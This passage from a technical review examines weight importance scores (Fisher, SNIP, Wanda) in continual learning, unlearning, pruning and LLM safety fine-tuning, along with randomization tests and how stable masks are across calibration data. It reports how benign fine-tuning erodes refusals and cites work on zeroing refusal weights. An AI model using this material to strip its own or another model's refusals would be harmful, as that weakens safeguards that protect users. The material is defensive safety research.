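| How the scores were computed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
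| True, exact, all training data | 84.91% |
| True, exact, 500 examples | 84.57% |
| True, one sampled label per example | 83.77% |
| Empirical | 83.28% |
| Empirical, squared after adding up each batch of 128 | 83.38% |
| No penalty | 69.53% |

The exact versions did best, but the gaps between versions were small compared with the gain of about 14 points that every version made over no penalty. The standard errors were about 0.7 points. Van de Ven did not test a penalty that treats all weights equally, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the scores.

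Researchers square whole-batch gradients for convenience, because common software returns one combined gradient per batch and squaring that is much faster than squaring each example's gradient separately. But gradients with opposite signs then cancel, as they can in the original SNIP method. For example, +1 and −1 average to 0, which squares to 0, while the correct score is 1. According to van de Ven, the popular software libraries Avalanche and PyCIL take this shortcut, which probably makes it the most common version in continual learning research.

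If gradients vary independently around zero, squaring the average of 128 of them gives, on average, 1/128 of the correct score. On an easier benchmark, van de Ven found that this shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. A larger λ can't fully correct the scores, because it scales them all equally, while weights whose gradients agree across examples lose less. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses the squared gradients that many training programs already accumulate, which usually come from whole batches too.

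Two recent papers try to stop the scores from shrinking as the model grows confident. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, flip the sign of every logit while computing the scores. With two possible answers, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.01 and raises the squared gradient from 0.0001 to 0.98. In one test with 100 image classes, accuracy after the last task rose from 5.76% with ordinary EWC to 58.94%. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, and the baseline may have combined the batch shortcut with an unsuitable λ.

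*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) instead divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the gradient at the model's outputs. Confident and uncertain examples then count about equally, except where the model is almost perfectly certain. The division also limits the damage from wrong labels. When Wiest trained small networks on 512 points with 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples supplied 78% of the total empirical Fisher score without the division and 5% with it.

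The practical gains are less dramatic. On an image benchmark, Wiest's version beat EWC by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07), and on language tasks the two did about equally well. Liu and Chang's sign flip did worse than ordinary EWC on the same benchmark in another of Wiest's comparisons (56.9% against 59.8%). It matched EWC on language tasks and did much better at image segmentation. The flaw is real, but there is little evidence so far that repairing it helps language models.

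### Selective synaptic dampening

EWC uses Fisher scores to hold weights in place. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), the unlearning method of Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, uses them to shrink weights. It computes each weight's score twice, once on the data to be forgotten and once on the full training data, and it selects the weight if

F(forget) > α · F(all)

It then multiplies each selected weight by

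β = λ · F(all) / F(forget), or by 1 if that is smaller

In most of their experiments, Foster and colleagues set α to 10 and λ (unrelated to the λ in EWC) to 1. Here is what happens with these settings to a weight of 0.5 whose score on the full data is 0.002:

| Score on the forget data | Ratio | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | none (not selected) | 0.5 |
| 0.022 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
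| 0.1 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With these settings, dampening shrinks every selected weight by more than 90%, so it is not much gentler than zeroing, even near the cut-off, where it was meant to be. For a face-recognition model, Foster and colleagues used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which shrinks every selected weight by more than 99.8%.

SSD is more specific than a plain ranking because it compares scores on two datasets, and a weight that matters for everything scores high on both. But the model's confidence can distort the ratio. Suppose the scores are empirical, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the forget data and 0.9 elsewhere. The squared logit gradients are then 0.0001 and 0.01. To be selected, a weight must move the forget logits about 32 times as strongly as the other logits, compared with about 3 times if confidence were equal. The facts that a model predicts most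 confidently could therefore be the hardest to locate.

SSD worked well in image classification by the usual measures. When Foster and colleagues used it to make a network forget the class "rocket", it changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to 0, while accuracy on the other 99 classes only fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. An older method that also relies on Fisher scores, but adds noise throughout the network, reduced accuracy on the other classes to 1.2%, so how the scores are used matters a great deal. Foster and colleagues compared SSD with retraining and other unlearning methods, but not with the same dampening of randomly chosen weights. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* reports an overlap of 0.83 to 0.94 between masks from empirical Fisher scores and masks from gradient size, so Fisher scores are not always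 very different from simpler ones.

### Rescaling can reverse a Fisher ranking

If the step between two consecutive layers is linear or a ReLU, multiplying all the weights in the first by 10 and dividing those in the second by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Chat models contain many such pairs, including two of the matrices in each attention layer.

The smallest example has one weight per layer, an input of 1 and the output w₂·w₁. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, then w₁ has the gradient w₂ and w₂ has the gradient w₁:

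| | Value | Gradient | Fisher score | SNIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ before | 0.2 | 3 | 9 | 0.6 |
| w₂ before | 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| w₁ after | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| w₂ after | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 0.6 |

The first layer's Fisher score falls a hundredfold and the second's rises a hundredfold, so the ranking reverses. The SNIP scores stay the same because the weight grows by the same factor as its gradient shrinks.

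A mask that keeps the top 1% of Fisher scores across a whole model therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Ranking the weights separately within each layer removes the effect of this particular rescaling.

Rescaling affects EWC and SSD less than it affects a plain ranking. After the rescaling, w₁ must move ten times as far to have the same effect on the output. Its squared movement is a hundred times larger and its score a hundred times smaller, so the EWC penalty is unchanged. SSD compares two scores for the same weight, and both change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) explains that with the full Fisher matrix, the invariance extends to every smooth way of rewriting the weights, including ones that mix them.

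### Fisher scores in safety fine-tuning

EWC's original problem closely resembles the loss of refusals during fine-tuning, with refusal as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested it on this problem directly. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on harmless data for mathematics, sentiment analysis or programming. They compared EWC with plain fine-tuning and five other methods. The first three columns show how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards:

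| Method | After maths | After sentiment | After code | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

EWC helped, but the model still failed to refuse many harmful requests after the maths training, and EWC reduced its programming ability by more than half. Two methods that don't use importance scores for weights offered a better trade-off overall: Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's internal activations close to those of the original, and Dark Experience Replay, which rehearses stored safety examples.

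Alssum and colleagues found that the EWC penalty preserves some safety, but they did not compare it with an equal penalty on every weight or with Fisher scores shuffled at random. Their results therefore don't show whether the Fisher scores put the largest penalties on the right weights. EWC might also do better with a different λ or another way of computing the scores.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* also uses the empirical Fisher, approximating it layer by layer from small batches once, at the start of fine-tuning. Scores computed only at the start can become outdated as training changes the weights.

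*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Fisher-weighted" penalty whose weights are average squared activations along selected directions. The paper tests it on guard models, which screen requests on behalf of other models. After fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples, one guard model's refusal rate dropped from 85% to 0%, and the penalty brought it back to 75%, though the test had only 20 harmful prompts. Because the formula for the weights contains no gradients, this result is not evidence for Fisher scores.

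Springer and colleagues used the Fisher matrix to predict damage from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and used the compressed matrices and the weight changes to calculate an overlap score, the sum of Fᵢⱼ·Δᵢ·Δⱼ from the KL formula. When all weights could change, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did the most harm. One exception was a collection of 100 harmless-looking instructions, which raised a Llama model's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, although its overlap score did not stand out clearly from those of the benign datasets.

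With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new directions that a matrix computed beforehand doesn't cover. Their theory also casts doubt on fixed scores more generally, because the curvature of the new task's loss can bend training towards sensitive weights that it initially avoided. The theory assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained for safety. It also uses the true Fisher, whereas the experiments used the empirical Fisher, computed from gradients on a dataset's answers.

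## Randomization tests: whether scores reflect what a model has learned

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing them with random numbers destroys what it learned, so an importance score that reflects that knowledge should change a lot. If the score barely changes, it must come mostly from something else, such as the input or the network's architecture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Two years later, pruning researchers ran similar tests on scores for weights.

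### Two tests for heatmaps

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a heatmap for a trained image classifier, replaced the output layer's weights with random values, and computed the heatmap again. They then worked back towards the input, randomizing one more layer or block at a time, until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely used classifier of photographs. They also randomized a single layer and left the others unchanged, which shows how much the heatmap depends on that layer.

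In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of a dataset, so that a picture of a seven might be labeled "two". They trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorized its examples and can only guess on new images. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot be used to learn how images relate to labels.

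Both tests need a measure of how similar two heatmaps are. One was rank correlation, which is 1 if the heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Another was SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two images patch by patch.

| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope of the output with respect to each pixel | Passed |
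| GradCAM | Coarse map from gradients at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. They changed in the label test but still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained model, produced very similar pictures. A viewer who sees a heatmap that traces the outline of a bird could therefore conclude that the classifier has recognized the bird, even though a classifier that has learned nothing would give much the same outline.

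### The same picture with different signs

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. After they randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the heatmaps still showed the bird in the input image, and their rank correlation with the original heatmaps stayed well above zero if the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

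The input causes this. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, at least when the baseline is black, so a black pixel scores zero whatever its gradient is, and a bright pixel tends to get a large score. Four pixels are enough to show the effect:

| Brightness | Gradient (trained) | Score (trained) | Gradient (random) | Score (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
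| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ignoring their signs, the four scores are in the same order for both networks, so the rank correlation is 1, but it drops to 0.2 when the signs are included.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the explanation by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, the SSIM between Inception v3's heatmaps before and after randomization was only about half as high, and the heatmaps soon looked random.

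They also ran the test on BERT, an older language model, after training it to tell positive from negative film reviews. The integrated gradients scores changed almost completely after randomization, with or without the multiplication, so the method seemed to pass on text although it had seemed to fail on images. A word enters BERT as a list of hundreds of numbers, and its score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative values cancel in the sum, and nothing in the list resembles the black background of an image.

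### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can cause a method to fail the randomization test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so the heatmap of a network that reads digits correctly should highlight it, and a random network's heatmap may well do the same. The two heatmaps then look alike even if the method works perfectly.

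Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network's output should depend on a specific part of the image, while a random network's should not. In one, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Plain gradients did the same, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer them to Guided Backpropagation. The evidence is a set of example heatmaps judged by eye. It shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a model has learned, but not how strongly or how often.

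Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a method does better on the test the more its heatmaps change. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh random noise each time would do extremely well, because its heatmaps before and after randomization would be unrelated. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for SSIM. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, so noise may explain part of the good result for plain gradients.

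Their other objection is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the model intact:

- If the lower layers ignore the grass around a golf ball, no later layer can react to it. A faithful heatmap must give the grass a low score both before and after the upper layers become random.
- Strong activations tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the strong group pushes the unit up, their theorem implies that the weak group pushes it up by more only about 3% of the time.
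- Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 image classes stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap should stay similar too, because the predictions did.

Chat models have skip connections around every attention and MLP layer, so this last point applies to them as well.

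Binder and colleagues then compared the test with a more direct measure of faithfulness. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 photographs and recorded how much the classifier's output fell. Guided Backpropagation had done worst in the randomization test, but here it and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The blurring test has weaknesses too. Partly blurred photographs differ from those the classifier was trained on, and a heatmap that merely finds the main object might do well for almost any classifier.

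Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the randomization test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

If a method always gives the same result for the same model, passing a randomization test shows that its scores depend on the weights, but not that they identify the important parts of the model. For example, random numbers generated using the weights as a seed would change completely whenever the weights changed, so they would pass the test but be useless as importance scores.

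If a method fails the test, its scores don't separate a trained model from a random one in the setting tested, so researchers shouldn't use them there to find out what training has added. Before rejecting the method altogether, they should check whether the comparison ignored the scores' signs, whether the task makes trained and random networks look alike, and whether the randomization changed the predictions.

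### What changes when the scores are for weights

Passing the weight test would prove nothing about SNIP scores, because a SNIP score is |w·g| and replacing w with a random number changes it automatically. A more informative test would keep the weights and disrupt the gradients, for instance by computing them on scrambled data.

A large weight tends to get a high SNIP score whatever the calibration set contains, just as a bright pixel tends to score highly in gradient times input. The logarithm of the score is log|w| + log|g|. If these two terms vary equally and independently across weights, two sets of scores computed with the same weights but unrelated gradients will still have logarithms with a correlation of 0.5, because half of their variation comes from the weights' sizes. Agreement between two SNIP rankings is therefore weak evidence that both reflect something about refusal. Fisher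 scores contain only the gradient, so they avoid this problem.

### Shuffled pruning masks

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested SNIP in its original use, pruning networks before training. They computed the scores on images with shuffled pixels and random labels, then trained the remaining weights on the correct data. These networks classified small photographs as accurately as networks whose scores came from the real images, so the real images had contributed nothing useful to the choice of weights.

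A pruning mask determines how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. Shuffling the mask within each layer preserves the number but makes the choice of weights random. Su and colleagues found that this did not reduce accuracy either. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) independently found that accuracy stayed the same or improved after shuffling. It tested SNIP and three other methods on networks including ResNet-50, a large image classifier.

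Su and colleagues went on to do without scores entirely. They set the share of weights to keep in each layer with a simple formula and chose the weights at random. In layer l of a ResNet with L layers, the share was proportional to

(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

so layers near the input kept more. They fixed the share for the final layer separately, and for VGG19, another classifier, they used a formula that falls faster. Here are some of their results, as accuracy on test images:

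| Network and dataset | Weights deleted | SNIP | Random within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 93.65% | 93.77% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 91.20% | 91.60% |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet | 90% | 61.65% | 60.94% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 98% | 47.97% | 60.11% |

The large gap in the last row probably arises because SNIP can leave some layers with hardly any weights when it deletes nearly everything.

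SNIP generally beats random deletion across the whole network, as Frankle and colleagues confirmed, but these studies show that it does so by finding good proportions of weights to delete from each layer. Someone who used only that comparison would wrongly conclude that SNIP had found the important weights. A layer-matched control, which randomly deletes the same number of weights from each layer as SNIP does, can distinguish the two explanations.

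Frankle and colleagues also inverted the scores, deleting the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest. This reduced accuracy for SNIP, so its scores carry some information. But inversion probably also changes how many weights each layer keeps, so the drop doesn't prove that SNIP distinguishes between weights in the same layer. For GraSP, a method that scores weights by their effect on the flow of gradients, inversion did not affect accuracy.

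The shuffling test has since become a common check. *Rare Gems* (2022) lists SNIP and GraSP among the methods that fail it. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) presents a method that learns masks by optimization. Those masks beat their shuffled versions, especially when few weights remained. So which individual weights are kept can matter even at or near the start of training, though SNIP doesn't find the right ones.

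All these SNIP results come from untrained networks. Before training, the weights in a layer are independent random draws from the same distribution, so one is about as useful as another. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) found that shuffling the mask barely changed the distribution of the remaining weights. Training gives individual weights different roles, so shuffling should do more damage in a trained network.

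Frankle and colleagues trained networks for a while, applied SNIP, and then trained the remaining weights on the full schedule. When they applied SNIP later, the final networks were more accurate, and shuffling reduced their accuracy more. Randomly pruned networks didn't improve this way, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

Su and colleagues report something similar for masks that keep the largest weights of a trained network. With 90% of the weights deleted, a ResNet32 reached 94.14% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 92.38% when they shuffled the values of the remaining weights within each layer, and to 93.01% when they used only half the data to find the mask.

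SNIP scores for a finished chat model may therefore contain information about individual weights, and the failures on untrained networks are no reason to dismiss them. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row, so layer proportions can't explain whatever their masks achieved.

A pruned network is also trained after the weights are selected, which can make up for a poor choice, whereas a chat model is not trained further after its refusal weights are zeroed. Masked updates for unlearning are closer to pruning in this respect, because training follows the selection.

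### Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 spots with no real effect produces about 50 false discoveries.

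*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from December 2025 that has since gone through revisions, argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a harder form. Several popular methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The paper separates four causes, which apply to importance scores for weights as follows:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or comes from running many tests without correction. A mask that changes with the choice of harmful requests has this problem.
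- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly. Single-weight scores have this problem if refusal depends on combinations of weights.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. One mask might contain a model's first harm detector and another its second, and each could account for the refusals.
- Mismatch between measure and claim: the measured quantity is not what the claim is about. A SNIP score estimates how the loss on certain refusals responds to a weight, which is different from showing that the weight "stores" safety.

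Larger samples and statistical corrections help with estimation error but can't solve non-identifiability. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that contains only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that contains only B. Neither more inputs nor a preference for the simplest explanation can distinguish the two.

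Intervening on the units will distinguish the explanations. If someone forces A to be 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B does not predict. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A. Only the explanation with both units predicts both results. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

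To catch the simpler errors, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on randomized versions of the model as well. If T is the measure of success and B is the number of randomized models, then

p = (1 + number of randomized models with T at least as high as the real model's) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 models can be enough for a result to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

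The paper tried this on probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Probes on BERT told positive from negative film reviews far better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT did so well that none of the real model's layers was significantly better. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the real model's middle layers beat the randomized copies. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. Much of that information was already in the numbers that represent the input words, although the model's final layers did significantly better than random ones.

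A random network can do this well because it passes on much of the information in its input. This means training added less than a comparison with chance would suggest, but it doesn't mean the trained model lacks the information. These experiments tested probes, so they don't show how often gradient scores for weights would fail the same test.

Complete randomization is also a low bar for safety edits, as the paper acknowledges for interpretability in general. A chat model with random weights produces gibberish, so almost any score computed on it will differ from the original. That reveals little about refusal in particular. The paper lists more demanding comparisons:

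- randomizing only one block of the network;
- rotating the activations at one layer at random;
- shuffling the labels;
- using a checkpoint from partway through training.

For refusal, a natural choice of checkpoint is the model just before safety training. If the same weights already scored highest in that checkpoint, the scores mostly reflect abilities the model had before it learned to refuse.

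### Tests on language models

Few studies have applied randomization tests to scores for the neurons or weights of language models. The closest recent one is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which looks for "communities" of neurons that can account for a model's predictions. It compared eight ways of scoring neurons on a million prompts, each time selecting the top five neurons in every layer. As a control, it randomly swapped neurons between communities within the same layer, which preserved the size of each community, the layers it covered and how often each neuron appeared.

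Scores based on activations alone produced communities that explained between 2.53% and 2.74% of the prompts, slightly less than the shuffled control. Every score that used gradients did substantially better than the control. This is good evidence that gradients can identify particular neurons, not just the right layers, at least for predicting the next word.

Other studies use weaker controls. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) selected 5% of a model's neurons by their activations and switched them off, which cut accuracy on a reasoning task from 62.14% to 13.27%. Switching off the same number of random neurons cut it to 41.89%. Without this control, the whole 49-point drop would have seemed to come from the selection, although random damage of the same size caused a drop of about 20 points. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) also draws its random neurons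 from the whole model, so its control doesn't separate the effect of choosing particular neurons from the effect of choosing particular layers.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) comes closer to a matched control. It identified "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse, then removed the same number of random neurons from each type of weight matrix. The random removals did far less damage. It also tested neurons with unusually large weights to check whether size alone explained the effect.

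All four comparisons randomize which neurons are selected and leave the model unchanged. They can show that the selected neurons matter more than others, but not whether the same neurons would have scored just as highly before the model learned the behaviour.

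## How much the selected parts depend on the calibration data

If a particular set of weights produces a chat model's refusals, scoring the model on different harmful requests should select roughly the same set. A selection that changes with the requests is harder to trust, because a safety edit has to work on new requests too. Li and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by running several published methods on ten calibration sets each. Agreement between the selections was low, although their measure understates it.

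### Ten calibration sets

For each method, one of the ten sets was the one its inventors had used. Li and colleagues drew the other nine, of the same size, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection of harmful questions. For SNIP and Wanda, each set paired 128 harmful requests with short refusals, and the masks kept between 1% and 9% of the weights in each weight matrix. The models were two sizes of Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

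The ten-way overlap compares all ten masks at once. Li and colleagues calculated it twice, the second time after removing the parts that also scored highly on ordinary instructions:

| Method | What it selects | Ten-way overlap | After removing general-purpose parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
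| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

SafeNeuron scores a neuron by how much the model's internal representation changes when the neuron is removed, and keeps the neurons that score highly for every request in the set. NLSR trains LoRA matrices to produce an especially safe version of the model, compresses them, and keeps the largest 20% of the numbers. Its overlap of 0.01 on Mistral may be due more to variation in that training than to where refusals are encoded in the model.

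Wanda masks also had low agreement, and Wanda doesn't use gradients, so the problem is not specific to gradient scores. But SNIP masks agreed less than Wanda masks. Both scores include the size of the weight, which is the same for every calibration set, so the difference must come from the other factor, which is the gradient in SNIP and the activation size in Wanda. Gradients apparently vary more between sets of requests than activation sizes do. That variation could be noise or information about the requests that Wanda scores don't capture.

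### What an overlap of 0.29 means

At a cut-off of 1%, the ten SNIP masks for Llama-2-7B-chat had an overlap of 0.29. To interpret this, it helps to know what chance would produce. Two random selections of 1% have 0.01% of all weights in common and cover 1.99% between them, so their overlap is about 0.005. For selections of a fraction q, the formula is

expected overlap of two random selections ≈ q / (2 − q)

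which gives 0.047 for selections of 9% and 0.11 for selections of 20%. For ten random selections of 1%, the expected ten-way overlap is about 10⁻¹⁹. The SNIP masks are therefore nowhere near random.

It is tempting to read 0.29 as meaning that the masks have 29% of their weights in common, but the true share is higher. A weight counts as shared only if all ten masks contain it, while a single mask is enough to add it to the denominator. Adding another calibration set can therefore only lower the overlap or leave it unchanged. Here are four ways in which ten masks of 1,000 weights each could produce the same figure:

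| What the masks contain | In all ten | In at least one | Ten-way overlap | Average overlap of two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 common weights, plus 200 that no other mask has | 800 | 2,800 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 500 common weights, plus 500 that each appear in four masks | 500 | 1,750 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 316 common weights, plus 684 that each appear in nine masks | 316 | 1,076 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Nine identical masks, and a tenth that has 450 weights in common with them | 450 | 1,550 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

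The first and third rows are close to the extremes. If x is the fraction of each mask that all ten share, the number of weights in at least one mask, as a multiple of the mask size, lies between

x + 10·(1 − x)/9 and x + 10·(1 − x)

The lower value applies when each remaining weight appears in nine masks, and the upper value when each appears in only one. Dividing x by each value and setting the result to 0.29 gives x = 31% and x = 80%. The ten-way figure alone is not enough to narrow this range, but it implies that two masks share, on average, at least two thirds of their weights, which is a pairwise overlap of about 0.5, a hundred times the chance level.

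The cut-off also makes the scores look less consistent than they are. Suppose the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve, and the scores from two calibration sets have a correlation of 0.9. The two rankings are then very similar, but the top 1% of each shares only about 54% of its weights, an overlap of 0.37. This is because many weights score close to the cut-off, and a small change in score moves them across it. Under the same assumption, masks that share two thirds of their weights come from scores with a correlation of about 0.95.

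Some of that correlation is unrelated to refusal, because every SNIP ranking of a model uses the same weight sizes. The overlap between a mask from harmful requests and a mask from harmless text would be a stricter baseline than chance. If the ten masks overlapped no more than those two do, their agreement would not be evidence about refusal.

### Removing the general-purpose weights

The second calculation gives indirect evidence on this point. For Llama-2-7B-chat, Li and colleagues removed from the 1% masks every weight that ranked in the top 2% for ordinary instructions, and the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18.

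Removing weights lowers an overlap only if the weights that all ten masks share are more likely to be removed than the rest. Suppose that, in the first row of the table above, 400 of the 800 common weights also matter for ordinary instructions and no other weights do. Removing those 400 leaves 400 common weights out of 2,400, an overlap of 0.17.

So the masks from the ten sets overlapped most on weights that the model also needs for other work. This is unsurprising, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. The remaining weights are the best candidates for an edit that affects only refusal. Their selection depends more on the calibration set, though the overlap is still far above chance. If the reduced masks are still about equal in size, an overlap of 0.18 means that between 20% and 69% of the weights in each mask are common to all ten.

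The remaining instability could still matter in practice. If two 1% masks for a model with seven billion weights share two thirds of their weights, each contains about 23 million weights that the other lacks. Freezing only one mask would leave those 23 million weights in the other free to change.

Whether that would weaken refusals depends on what those weights do. They may be borderline cases with little effect. Li and colleagues compared the masks but did not test how edits based on different masks perform. They present their results as a diagnosis of inconsistency, not a refutation of the effectiveness shown in earlier papers. They suggest several explanations: safety may be spread widely through the model, a safety region may exist but lack clear boundaries, or other neurons may take over when someone freezes the region.

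### Similar requests give similar masks

Nine of the ten sets came from the same collection and covered almost the same mix of topics. The original set differed from them, and it clearly affected the results for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues added the sets one at a time and recalculated the overlap of the neurons that remained after removing the general-purpose ones. When they started with the original set, the last addition lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, so the overlap appeared to be stabilizing. When they added the original set last, the overlap dropped by 23.7%. The original set's overlap with each of the others was also at least 0.10 lower than the overlap between any other pair.

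This resembles the last row of the table, but the effect is milder. The selected parts will therefore appear more stable when a researcher resamples one collection than when they bring in requests from elsewhere.

Li and colleagues then built calibration sets that each covered a single topic. For SNIP and Wanda, the topics were cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. For each pair of topics, they used a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers to measure how similar the requests were, and compared this with the overlap of the two masks. For the masks without general-purpose weights, the correlation was between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, which they tested on twelve topics, it was only 0.12 to 0.28.

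The SNIP and Wanda correlations are rough because five topics make only ten pairs, and each topic appears in four of them. For SNIP on the smaller Llama model, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.55 and not statistically significant (p-values from 0.10 to 0.13). The evidence is stronger for Wanda, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77.

A model may use partly different weights to refuse requests on different topics, so a mask that varies with the topic of the calibration data is not necessarily flawed. If it does, anyone who wants to protect refusal in general would need a calibration set that covers every topic of concern, and 128 examples may be too few.

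### A layer-based method that could not be reproduced

SafeLayer, which doesn't use gradients, looks for a block of consecutive layers responsible for safety. Its first step compares the model's internal states after a harmful question and a harmless one. These states are similar in the early layers and begin to diverge in the middle layers. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with ten sets of harmful questions on all four models they tried.

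The second step is supposed to locate the block exactly. It multiplies the weights in a candidate block by a constant and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. It repeats the count as the block grows one layer at a time, and sets the upper edge where refusals peak, or where they are fewest if the constant is below 1.

Li and colleagues could not replicate this step. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they used keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. Neither reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model. For Phi-3, the lowest point seemed to come at the last layer, which did not match the published result.

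Differences in counting could explain that failure, but not why the peaks moved when Li and colleagues kept the GPT-4 judge and changed the questions. On Llama-2, the curves for three sets of questions peaked at various points between layers 16 and 29. On Llama-3, they peaked at layers 13, 16 and 28. The model clearly treats harmful and harmless questions differently from the middle layers onward, but this method does not reveal a fixed block of layers that controls refusal.

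### How circuits vary between prompts

Unstable masks could come from errors in the scores or from real differences between requests. In small models, where exact tests are feasible, researchers can separate the two for circuits, which are sets of connections between components thought to carry out a particular task.

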